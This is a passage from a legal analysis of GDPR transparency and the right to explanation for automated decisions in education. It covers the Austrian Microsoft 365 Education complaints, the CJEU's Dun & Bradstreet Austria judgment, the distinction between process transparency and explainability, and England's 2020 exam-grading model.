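The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) focused its joint enforcement action for 2026 on the duty to inform people about the use of their data. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 national authorities are taking part and planned to contact controllers in various sectors, either to enforce the rules or to gather facts. Brandenburg's authority chose to focus on recruitment agencies. The authorities were to compare their findings in the second half of the year and then draft a joint report, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. The EDPB adopted its report on the 2025 action, which covered the right to erasure, in 2026, so a transparency report in 2027 would fit the pattern.

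### When a school uses a supplier's system

As the controller, a school must inform its pupils about a licensed program even if only the supplier knows how it works. Article 28(3)(e) requires a processor to help the controller respond when people exercise their rights. If the school and the supplier decide together why and how to process the data, they are joint controllers. Article 26 then requires them to agree on who provides which information and to make the essence of that arrangement available to pupils. Pupils can exercise their rights against either of them.

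Responsibility can also cover one stage of the processing and not the next. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which made visitors' browsers send data to Facebook. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data and had to inform visitors about both, but was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

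A school cannot leave its supplier out of the privacy notice just because it sends student numbers instead of names. The Court ruled on a similar case in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had passed coded comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte without mentioning Deloitte in its privacy notice. The Court held, under the parallel rules for EU bodies, that the duty to name recipients depends on whether the body can identify the people when it collects the data, not on whether the recipient can.

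### Microsoft 365 Education

In an Austrian case, none of the bodies involved could, or would, give a full account of the data that a school's software processed about a pupil. The girl attended a federal secondary school and had a Microsoft 365 Education account, which the school used for email, documents and online lessons. The education ministry had negotiated a framework agreement with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, and in 2018 the school's management chose Microsoft from several providers. When the girl's father asked for this information in August and October 2023, the school and the ministry sent general information about the product. Microsoft referred the family to whoever operated the software, which meant the school.

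In June 2024 the pupil, represented by her father and the privacy organisation noyb, complained to Austria's data protection authority. The complaint named the school, the regional education directorate, the ministry and Microsoft Corporation, the American parent company. LinkedIn, OpenAI and the advertising platform Xandr appeared in log data her representatives had obtained from her account, and no one had explained why.

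The school and the ministry said that Microsoft was a processor that used some data for limited business purposes of its own. Microsoft said that its Irish subsidiary was the processor and the parent company only a sub-processor. At a hearing in January 2025, which Microsoft did not attend, the ministry's representatives could not explain which cookies the software set or what Microsoft meant by "business modelling", one of its purposes for using data. The authority got the impression that Microsoft had not told the ministry everything during the contract negotiations.

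In October 2025, more than two years after the father's first request, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided largely in the pupil's favour. It held that the school and the ministry were joint controllers for the use of the software. Austrian law made the school's management responsible for pupils' rights and the ministry responsible for the IT systems, but the authority treated this as an internal division of work, so the pupil could turn to either. The complaint against the education directorate failed because the directorate had no influence on the processing.

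Microsoft Corporation was also a controller, for the data it used for its own purposes. The company dismissed a published list of these purposes as a marketing document for customers. The authority was not persuaded, because the Microsoft group had published the list itself and the company had admitted in the proceedings that it processed data for some of its own business activities.

The decision divides the breaches and the remedies as follows.

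| Body | Breach | Order |
|---|---|---|
| School and ministry | Article 13 (late and incomplete information) and Article 15 (incomplete answer to the request) | Within ten weeks, give the pupil her data and the missing information, including a description of the cookies and of what went to Microsoft |
| Microsoft Corporation | Article 15 | Within four weeks, give her the data it used for its own purposes, explain those purposes intelligibly, and disclose whether data went to LinkedIn, OpenAI or Xandr |
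| All three | Use of technically unnecessary cookies without consent | Within ten weeks, check for remaining data from these cookies and delete any they find |

Lack of access to some of the data did not excuse the school and the ministry. The Datenschutzbehörde held that Microsoft had to help them, whether it was a controller or only a processor, and set the longer deadline because they would probably have to get the information from the company first. Following the Fashion ID ruling, the authority held them responsible for the data that went to Microsoft, but not for what Microsoft then did with the data.

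The authority found that Microsoft had explained general terms such as "business activities" with other general terms, which was too abstract for Article 12, especially because the complainant was a minor. A list of cookies that Microsoft submitted in February 2025 did not count as an answer either, because it had no recognisable connection to the pupil and gave no purposes, storage periods or recipients. The vague notice for the fictional university would fail for similar reasons.

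Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025, according to the case log in noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*. The appeal was still pending in January 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed, so the decision on who is a controller may not be final.

In January 2026, the authority decided a second complaint, about the tracking itself. Heise's *Not allowed* reports that it found Microsoft had placed cookies on a pupil's devices without a legal basis, and ordered the company to stop using technically unnecessary cookies for her data without consent. Microsoft had four weeks to comply. According to noyb (2026), the school and the ministry said they had not known about the cookies before the complaints. SpaceDaily reports that a Microsoft spokesperson defended the product and told the news agency AFP that the company was reviewing the decision.

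Neither decision involved an automated result, but the difficulty would be the same with a marking program or a dropout model. A school can tell pupils only what it knows, which depends on what information it demanded from the supplier before signing the contract. Few schools can demand much. Even the European Commission took until 2025 to bring its own use of Microsoft 365 into line with the rules for EU bodies, after the EDPS, which supervises those bodies, opened an investigation in May 2021. A ministry that negotiates for all its schools has a better chance of getting the information than a single head teacher, provided that it asks the supplier what the cookies are for.

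### The proposed exemption in Article 13(4)

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would release some controllers from the duty to inform. At present, Article 13(4) exempts a controller only from giving people information they already have. The proposal would extend this exemption to data that a controller collects within a "clear and circumscribed" relationship, if the controller's activity is not data-intensive and it has reasonable grounds to assume that people already know who it is and why it wants the data. The exemption would not apply if the controller passes the data to other recipients, sends it outside the EU or takes automated decisions under Article 22(1), or if the processing is likely to create a high risk.

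A university that lets a program reject applicants would therefore still have to give them the full notice. It is less clear whether the same applies to a dropout score that only informs a tutor, because the exclusion refers to automated decisions and not to profiling in general. But such a system would almost always fail the other conditions, since it needs a lot of data and usually a supplier, who counts as a recipient.

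The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft kept the exemption but described it more narrowly. Recital 36 gives the example of a craftsman and his clients, and adds associations and sports clubs that use data only to manage their members and activities. The recital excludes employment, relations with public bodies, and private bodies that perform a task in the public interest. State schools and public universities would still have the full duty to inform people, as would many private schools. A self-employed piano teacher might no longer need a privacy notice, though her pupils could still ask for their data under Article 15.

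The same draft has another exception that universities are more likely to use. A controller that reuses its data for scientific research would not have to inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, for instance because it did not expect to do research when it collected the data and no longer has contact details. It would instead have to inform them indirectly, for example by publishing the information. A university could hardly rely on this exception to study dropout among its current students, since it has all their email addresses, but it probably could for students who left fifteen years ago.

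## Whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

A student who has failed an automatically marked exam wants to know why, but a privacy notice cannot tell her because it describes the program before it has assessed anyone. No article of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation, and lawyers argued for more than eight years over whether the regulation nevertheless gives one. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that it does, for automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1).

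The debate grew quickly after Goodman and Flaxman published *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), a paper for computer scientists. They predicted that the new law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. They wrote that an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions. A loan applicant could then find out which features counted most, and whether belonging to a minority made a refusal more likely. Their legal argument was brief, and they changed its basis from recital 71 in the first version to Articles 13 and 14 in a later one.

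### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument for the right runs as follows:

1. Articles 13 to 15 require controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.
2. Article 22(3) gives people the right to contest such decisions.
3. Nobody can contest a decision without understanding it.
4. Recital 71 includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have.

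A university that uses software to reject an applicant would therefore have to tell her why. Most of the objections come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017).

Wachter and colleagues read "the logic involved" as the way a system works in general, which is all that a notice under Articles 13 and 14 can describe. Article 15 uses the same words and also refers to "envisaged consequences", which are in the future. But a person can invoke Article 15 at any time, including after a decision, and Wachter and colleagues conceded that the wording alone did not settle the matter.

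The minimum safeguards listed in Article 22(3) include the right to contest a decision but not a right to an explanation. The list also doesn't apply to decisions authorised by law, the usual kind in public education, because the authorising law has to provide the safeguards. Supporters of a right to an explanation point to the words "at least", which introduce the list. IAPP's *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR* argues that these words leave room for further safeguards, such as an explanation. The words do allow for an explanation, but they don't oblige anyone to provide one.

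People can contest some decisions they do not understand, so the claim that nobody can is too strong. A student can ask a lecturer to re-mark her essay without knowing why the program gave it 41%, and if she can see her data, she can correct a wrong submission date. But she cannot argue that the program penalised her for something irrelevant, such as the length of her sentences, unless she knows the reasons for her mark.

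Recital 71, like every recital, is not binding, and the drafting history further weakens the case for a right to an explanation. In 2013 Parliament wanted to put the explanation in the article itself, but the Council preferred the recital, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues inferred that the legislators had deliberately kept the right non-binding. They added that a regulator can hardly fine a controller for breaching a duty that the law does not clearly state. Edwards and Veale were also doubtful in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), calling the combination of article and recital a "strange mishmash of texts" that different countries might interpret differently.

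### General workings or individual reasons

Wachter and colleagues distinguished an explanation of how a system functions from an explanation of a specific decision. An account of the system covers such things as its criteria, decision trees and general purpose. To explain a specific decision, the controller has to give the reasons and circumstances of one case, for example how much weight each feature had or with which group the system compared the person. They also separated explanations before a decision from explanations after it. For an admissions program, the possibilities look like this:

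| | How the system works | Why it reached this result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | "We rank applicants by grades, a test and a personal statement." | Impossible, unless the model is simple and the university discloses it fully |
| After the decision | The same statement | "Your test result put you below the cut-off." |

In their view, the GDPR required only the middle column, even if the applicant asked afterwards. They called this a "right to be informed".

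Their best evidence was how countries had applied the 1995 directive, which had already given people a right to know the logic involved. Germany's data protection act let people ask for the "logical structure" of the processing and, under a separate provision, for the main reasons for an unfavourable decision. The separate provision would have been unnecessary if the logic had included the reasons. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its formula secret, including the weights and comparison groups, although the court did not regard the score as an automated decision. Austria's data protection commission mostly required an account of how the system worked, but in 2007 it indicated that people might also be entitled to the criteria and their weights, with trade secrets considered case by case.

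Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), replied that a right to learn how a system works is already a right to an explanation, so the title of the paper they were answering overstated its argument. They feared that the first company to defend such a case would cite that title. They found the right in Articles 13 to 15 and used Article 22 and recital 71 only as support. They argued that information is meaningful if the person concerned, who usually has no technical training, can understand it and act on it. For instance, she should be able to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. They opposed a fixed list of what the information must include because it might rule out useful models that a controller could explain in some other way.

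They also criticised the distinction between general workings and individual reasons. Most machine-learning models are deterministic, so once trained they always return the same output for the same input. Anyone with a complete description of the model and an applicant's data can therefore work out her result, and the model has no special rules for her case left to reveal. The timing of an explanation also matters less, because the controller can work out the result as soon as it has the data.

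This is correct, but it assumes a complete description of the model, which neither side thought the GDPR required and which an applicant could not use if the model had millions of parameters. With a partial description, there is still a difference between explaining the system and explaining a decision. An applicant may know that grades usually matter most and still not know that her personal statement decided her case. Selbst and Powles recognised this problem with unusual cases and answered that such information would not be meaningful to that person. That is a good answer, but it relies on the word "meaningful" rather than on determinism. They also allowed that models with random outputs might come into use. Language models now commonly work this way, and one that marks essays can give the same essay different marks on two runs.

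Other scholars took positions between the two camps. Malgieri and Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), argued that people often cannot understand an algorithm even if they know about it, and that sometimes the controller cannot either. By "legibility" they mean both openness and comprehensibility, so handing over the program code would not be enough. Kaminski, in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), accepted a right to information about individual decisions but thought the debate over it had obscured the GDPR's wider system of accountability.

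The regulators did not settle the dispute. In its draft guidelines of 2017, the Article 29 Working Party took Article 15 to offer people general oversight of the processing, but not the reasons for an individual result. The final version of February 2018 called for information comprehensive enough for people "to understand the reasons for the decision", but elsewhere called only for general information about the factors and their aggregate weight. Casey (2018), in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, read the guidance as confirming the right, though perhaps not a right to a complete individual explanation. Some judges were more willing to require an explanation. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision, relying on Article 15 in light of Article 22 (Mostowy, 2022).

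### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU decided the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, that rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

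It had given her little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". This information made no sense, because the score showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the firm had breached Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify its silence. That ruling became final, but it did not specify what the firm had to disclose. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it thought the firm had done enough, although the firm had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, this time in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to determine exactly what she could demand. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

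- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that the firm had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

If everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same number of points, for example, CK would need to know where that band begins and ends. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), the Court's adviser in the case, describes this list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as full information on at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation.

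The list would have exposed both the formula and other people's data. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice about the scope of Article 15(1)(h). The Court suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA and gave judgment on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won in Austria.

### How the Court reached a right to an explanation

The Court began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. The English "meaningful" and its German equivalent can mean both easy to understand and of some value. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions have words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The article therefore covers all relevant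 information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a result automatically. Article 12 also requires the controller to present this information concisely and in plain language.

The Court also relied on the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people put their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). It held that those rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision. This is a more careful version of the old premise about understanding. It is consistent with the example of the student who asks for a re-mark without knowing why she failed, since she can still contest the mark, but less effectively.

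The Court turned to recital 71 only after that. Under the recital, the safeguards "should" include an explanation, but the Court wrote that a person "must" have the right to obtain one. It avoided the objection that recitals are not binding by basing the right on Article 15(1)(h), which it read as giving "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The phrase comes from de la Tour's opinion. The academic debate reached the Court through that opinion, which cited Selbst and Powles for the functional reading of "meaningful information" and Malgieri and Comandé for the comparison of language versions.

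Under the ruling, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. Because of the words "actually applied", a university cannot comply by sending a rejected applicant the general description from its privacy notice. However, the Court had restated the Vienna court's question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation, and it left that word out of its answer.

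According to the Court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Most people could not understand the formula, and a full record of the steps would make the few that mattered hard to find. However complex the system is, the controller must still explain the decision in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used.

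The Court also suggested what might work. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Suppose a university gives applicants marks out of 100 for school grades, an admissions test and a personal statement, and weights them at 60%, 30% and 10%. It admits everyone who reaches 68 points. An applicant with marks of 70, 60 and 50 gets

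0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 65.

The university could tell the applicant that she missed a place by three points and would have got one with 70 in the test instead of 60. She could understand that without the formula, and she could check whether her test mark was right. Getting 80 for the personal statement would also have been enough. But if a second program marked the statement, she still wouldn't know why it gave her 50 or what a statement worth 80 looks like.

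The Court dealt separately with the contradiction in CK's case. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it actually produced for the phone company, CK could obtain it under her right of access. The firm would also have to explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it had sent her.

### Trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant circles, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects such secrets against requests for access, but adds that controllers should not refuse to provide all information as a result. Austria's data protection act went further and, as a rule, excluded access that would endanger a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party.

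The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) does not permit such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance how to balance interests that must be weighed in each case. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court. That body, rather than the controller, then weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all or part of the material.

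Under these rules, CK is entitled to the first item on the expert's list, her own data. She probably cannot insist on the formula, because the Court accepted the Working Party's view that controllers need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. The authority or the court would have to examine the list of other people's scores before she could see any of it. It is less clear whether she is entitled to the values for each factor and the intervals. Without them it is difficult to say how a change in her data would have changed her score, but the Court left that decision to the judges in Vienna.

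A university that uses a supplier's marking software can no longer simply pass on the supplier's refusal to explain it. It would have to give the authority the secret weights, which it can do only if its contract entitles it to obtain them. A university that wrote its own program and never sells it would struggle to show that the secret has commercial value. It may be more worried that students who know the criteria will write to suit the program, but that does not make the criteria a trade secret.

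The procedure puts the student at a disadvantage, as the Vienna court pointed out. She may never see the material that determines whether her explanation is adequate, so she has to trust the authority's reading of it. The Court did not say whether a controller has to submit the material as soon as it withholds something or only once the person complains or sues. Waiting for a complaint is more practical, since no authority could review every partial refusal, but many students will never complain. De la Tour expected few conflicts of this kind because he thought controllers do not have to disclose algorithms.

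### What the judgment leaves open

Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right to an explanation. The Court's own words leave little doubt that the right exists, so the caution makes more sense for the extent of the right. Wachter and colleagues' claim that people can demand only an account of the general system is no longer tenable.

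The warning that the right is narrow in scope still stands. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) uses "automated decision-making" for systems that replace human decisions and for those that support them, but the Court ruled only on decisions under Article 22(1). Since SCHUFA, these include scores on which someone else draws strongly. If a lecturer carefully reviews a suspicion score before finding a student guilty of cheating, Article 15(1)(h) does not expressly oblige the university to explain the score. The Court had no reason to consider a wider duty. Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for some decisions of this kind.

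It is also unclear how far a person must be able to check an explanation. De la Tour wanted it to be complete enough for the person to verify, with an objectively verifiable link between the method and the result, and he wanted controllers to describe how they had weighted the criteria. The Court required neither. It pointed out that people can check their own data under the general right of access, but a program can still apply the wrong procedure to correct data. CK noticed a problem because the refusal did not fit with a good score. A student given a plausible but false explanation of her mark would have no such clue. The supervisory authority can demand the necessary information from the university, but only if someone gives it a reason to investigate.

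The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find a statement of how different data would have changed the result sufficient for profiling like CK's. It did not approve such statements for every case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, had proposed this type of explanation as a way around the technical barriers. Such a statement can be true and useful but still incomplete. The applicant who is told she needed ten more marks in the test does not learn whether her postcode also counted against her.

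The hardest cases involve models whose makers cannot summarise the reasons for a result. CK's score came from factors, values and a formula, which an expert could set out in a list of four items, but no comparable list exists for a neural network that marks essays. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes systems whose decision procedures even their designers cannot access, because the ability to decide emerges from the interaction of the code with complex training data. She concludes that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) disagrees, arguing that complexity does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation. The Court did not take a side on the technical question, but it ruled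 that complexity is no excuse, so the legal duty remains even if Taylor is right about the technology.

A university with such a network could describe in general terms how the supplier trained it, but that would not describe the procedure actually applied to one essay. It could also build a simpler model that imitates the network, or ask a language model to justify its own mark, but either account might sound convincing and still differ from whatever produced the mark. Selbst and Powles accepted in 2017 that if the law demands something a technology cannot provide, nobody can use that technology without changing the law or breaking it. The Court did not go that far, but a duty without an exception for complexity seems to lead to the same result. The university could still use the network to suggest marks to a lecturer who reads the essays herself and can give her own reasons.

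## Process transparency and explainability told apart

A university that cannot explain why a neural network gave an essay 41% may still be able to tell its students who built the network, which essays the supplier trained it on, how often it agrees with human examiners, and whom to ask for a second opinion. Regulators and software companies use "transparency" to mean both this kind of information and the reasons behind a single mark. A student who receives a file about the system can therefore easily overlook that it doesn't explain her own mark.

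Process transparency is openness about how an organisation builds, governs and uses a system. It covers the system's purposes, data and criteria, the people responsible for it, the checks on it and the routes of appeal. Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a model's behaviour, or for one of its outputs, in terms a person can understand. An organisation can be open about its process as soon as it decides to, but explainability depends on the model and on the methods available for studying it.

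| | Process transparency | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | How an organisation built the system, governs it and uses it | How the model behaves in general, or why it gave one output |
| Audience | Everyone the system may affect, as well as regulators, auditors and journalists | For one output, the person concerned and whoever reviews her case; for general behaviour, mostly developers and auditors |
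| Timing | Before the first use, with updates after every change | For general behaviour, once the model exists; for one output, usually after the result |
| Evidence needed | Records, contracts, test results, minutes, a list of who is responsible for what | The model or a way to query it, the person's data, and some assurance that the account matches what the model did |
| Who can supply it | The controller, with documents from the supplier | Whoever has access to both the model and the data, which may be only the supplier |
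| What it lets a person do | Judge whether anyone should use the system, find the responsible people, complain about the practice | Find a mistake in her own case, contest the result, learn what would have changed it |

In a simple system, one document can provide both process transparency and explainability. If a university publishes the fixed weights by which it ranks applicants, it has disclosed its criteria, and anyone who knows an applicant's marks can explain her result. When a neural network marks essays, publishing the marking criteria doesn't explain the result. The criteria might include "quality of argument", but that describes what human examiners looked for in the training essays. The network learned whatever patterns predicted their marks, and those patterns may have little to do with argument.

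### Where others draw the line

The most detailed official guidance on the subject is *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute. The ICO is Britain's data protection authority, and the institute is the country's national centre for AI research. The guidance uses "explanation" to cover two kinds, process-based and outcome-based, which the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* defines. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good governance in designing and using the system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision in everyday language.

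The ICO applies this division to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. For an essay-marking program, the process half of the data explanation covers where the training essays came from, who chose them, and how the developers dealt with gaps and bias. The outcome half covers which of a student's data the program used for her mark. The ICO concedes that the responsibility explanation, which covers who runs the system and who reviews its decisions, is strictly speaking all process.

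Process-based explanation is therefore the same as process transparency. Outcome-based explanation only partly matches explainability. It leaves out a model's general behaviour, such as whether long essays tend to score well, but includes the human reasoning behind a decision, which no technique for explaining models can provide. If a lecturer makes the final decision with the program's help, the university has to explain how and why she reached her judgement, as well as what the program contributed. The guidance is not binding in the EU and may change. The current web version, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has been under review since Britain passed its Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025.

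Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), sorted explanations differently. A model-centred explanation gives everyone the same information about a model. It can include the intentions behind the model, a summary of its training data, its accuracy on new cases, how the developers tested it, and a simplified account of how it generally turns inputs into outputs. A subject-centred explanation starts from one person's data and answers questions such as these:

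- What changes in my data would have changed the result?
- Which cases in the training data most resemble mine?
- What are the people like who received the same treatment as I did?
- Does the model make more mistakes with people like me than with others?

Edwards and Veale's model-centred category includes both process transparency and explainability. Most of the items on its list are process transparency, but the simplified general account is explainability, because it describes what the model does and nobody can write it without studying the model. The category still helps a university that has to write to a student check whether a text is about her. If the university could send the same text to everyone, the text is model-centred, however technical it looks.

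Other definitions don't clearly separate the two. Bellas and colleagues treat transparency as a technical matter, mainly for developers, and put explainability in a separate "human" dimension. Yet Recital 27 of the AI Act, which they also quote, includes "appropriate traceability and explainability" in its definition of transparency. A supplier's promise of a "transparent" product is therefore too vague to rely on, and the school should ask which rows of the table above it covers.

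### Records, impact assessments and accountability

Besides the notices to students, the GDPR has three instruments of process transparency. All of them mainly serve the regulator.

Article 30 requires a controller to keep a record of its processing. The record must list the purposes, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it must also give the storage periods and a general description of the security measures. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt unless they process personal data more than occasionally, so a small school that records attendance every morning must still keep a record. The controller has to show the record to the supervisory authority on request, but does not have to show it to students. Students would not learn much from it, since an entry for a marking program could consist of "assessment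 of coursework; students; essays and marks; software supplier; one year after graduation". Article 30 does not require the record to include error rates, criteria or any explanation of how the program arrives at a mark.

Article 35 requires a more detailed impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The controller must describe the processing systematically, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify and assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. It must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, such as a student council. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before processing starts.

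Article 35(3)(a) makes an impact assessment compulsory for systematic and extensive evaluations of people "based on automated processing" that lead to decisions with significant effects. It omits the word "solely", which limits Article 22. If a university committee considers dropout scores carefully before withdrawing grants, its decisions are human ones and fall outside Article 22, but the university still needs an impact assessment for the scoring.

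Controllers have no general duty to publish the assessment. The Article 29 Working Party only recommended that they consider publishing a summary. A student can try to request the assessment under her country's freedom-of-information law if her university is public, but usually not if it is private. The assessment is also limited as evidence, because the controller writes it about its own project before the project has a track record. Article 35(11) calls for a review when the risks change, but that depends on someone noticing the change.

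Article 5(2) requires the controller to prove its compliance, including with the principles of fairness and accuracy. This duty, known as accountability, gives the other two instruments their practical value. If a student claims that a marking program treats second-language writers unfairly, and the university never tested for that, its proof of compliance has a gap. But the university owes that proof to the supervisory authority or the court, so the student may never see it.

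Edwards and Veale thought that impact assessments, certification and privacy by design might do more to improve algorithms than a right to an explanation. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that gives them no real power. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* they added that privacy law has long placed unreasonable burdens on the average individual. The criticism is fair when an eighteen-year-old has to investigate her own exam board. But relying on the other instruments moves the burden to supervisory authorities, which oversee every school, shop and hospital in the country and will read very few of the impact assessments.

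### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice requires a controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". That phrase involves both process transparency and explainability, since "procedure" sounds like the process and "actually applied" sounds like the reasons for one result.

The CJEU's phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" can reasonably be read as requiring process transparency. The court first derived "procedure and principles" from the general wording of Article 15(1)(h), without the words "actually applied". It noted that the right of access to this information "forms a whole" with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which a controller fulfils before any result exists. It also did not require disclosure of the algorithm. On this reading, a university could satisfy a rejected applicant's request with a good description of the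 admissions criteria and a list of the data it used.

The case for explainability is stronger. The Court tied the phrase to "a specific result", and no general description could have explained the credit agency's "actual" profiling in that case. The rule that complexity is no excuse would also be strange if it concerned process documents, because a model's complexity makes it harder to explain what the model did, but no harder to record who is responsible for it or where its training data came from.

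The phrase therefore concerns explainability, although the Court did not require a very detailed explanation. This means a university cannot answer a request for an explanation by sending its impact assessment. It also means the right to an explanation does not clearly entitle students to error rates, bias tests or the supplier's contract, even where these would help them more than the explanation.

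### One without the other

Imagine a university that publishes everything it has about its essay-marking network. Students can read the contract, the impact assessment and the 40,000 training essays, and they know which dean is responsible. In tests, the network came within five marks of the human examiners on 94% of essays. But nobody, including the supplier, can say why it gives a particular essay 41%.

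A student at this university can check whether the 94% falls to 80% for second-language writers, and if it does, she and her student union have an argument against using the network at all. But she cannot find out whether her own essay is among the 6% that the network gets badly wrong, so the most useful thing in the file is probably the address to which she can write for a human re-mark. A lottery for university places shows the distinction even more clearly, because the organisers can document every step in front of a notary and there will still be no reason why one applicant's number came up.

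A scholarship program might score applicants using six inputs and a short formula. The letter to a rejected applicant correctly tells her that two more points in maths would have won her the scholarship, and she can check the calculation herself. But she cannot see that the university chose the weights by analysing the counselling records of earlier students, which it had no right to use. The explanation of her result is complete, yet it does not reveal this unlawful use of data. A supervisory authority could find it in the impact assessment or, if the university left it out, by asking where the weights came from.

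An explanation can sometimes expose unlawful processing. If the letter had told her that late-night log-ins had taken four points off her score, she might have asked why the university was using its security logs to award scholarships. But this works only for data that went into her own result, and only if she knows why the university collected them.

These examples are invented and simplified. Three public systems in education, from England, France and Italy, show how well the distinction applies when governments are under pressure.

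### England's exam grades in August 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the pandemic. The GDPR still applied in Britain that year. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked schools to submit, for every subject, the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students. It then designed a statistical model to make the grades comparable between schools, and the exam boards ran it.

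For each school and subject, the model started with the grades of previous years, usually 2017 to 2019 for A levels. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. This produced a fixed number of each grade, which the model assigned in the order of the teachers' ranking. If a school with 20 candidates had two A*s and five As to assign, the student ranked eighth got a B, even if her teachers had given her an A.

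Teachers' grades counted only in small groups, where the statistics were too unreliable. If a group had up to about five students, taking past years into account, the teachers' grades stood. Between five and fifteen, the model gave them partial weight. The figures in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) show that the effects of these thresholds varied widely by subject. The statistical method alone determined the grades at 71% of schools in maths but only 2% in German. The share of A*s in Latin ended up 19 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.2 points in maths.

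On 13 August, students in England received their A-level results. The model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 teacher grades, or about 280,000. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and raised just over 2%. In its summary, Ofqual emphasized that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teachers' or within one grade of them. Both figures are correct, but a student whose university place depended on an A could lose it if the model lowered their grade by one.

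Ofqual disclosed a lot by the standards of public algorithms. It consulted on the principles of the model and issued a factsheet and a video. One of its criteria for choosing the model was how easily schools could understand it. It also published a simplified version of its impact assessment, the privacy impact statement (Ofqual, 2020), which explained the calculation in four steps. The technical report, with formulas, tests and rejected alternatives, runs to more than 300 pages. But Ofqual released it on results day, so outside statisticians could not examine the final model until the grades were out. Few people can have read the privacy statement closely beforehand either, since it gives Article 5(1)(e), the rule on storage periods, as the legal basis. Ofqual's *Privacy notice assessment and grading 2020* (2020) had correctly named Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest.

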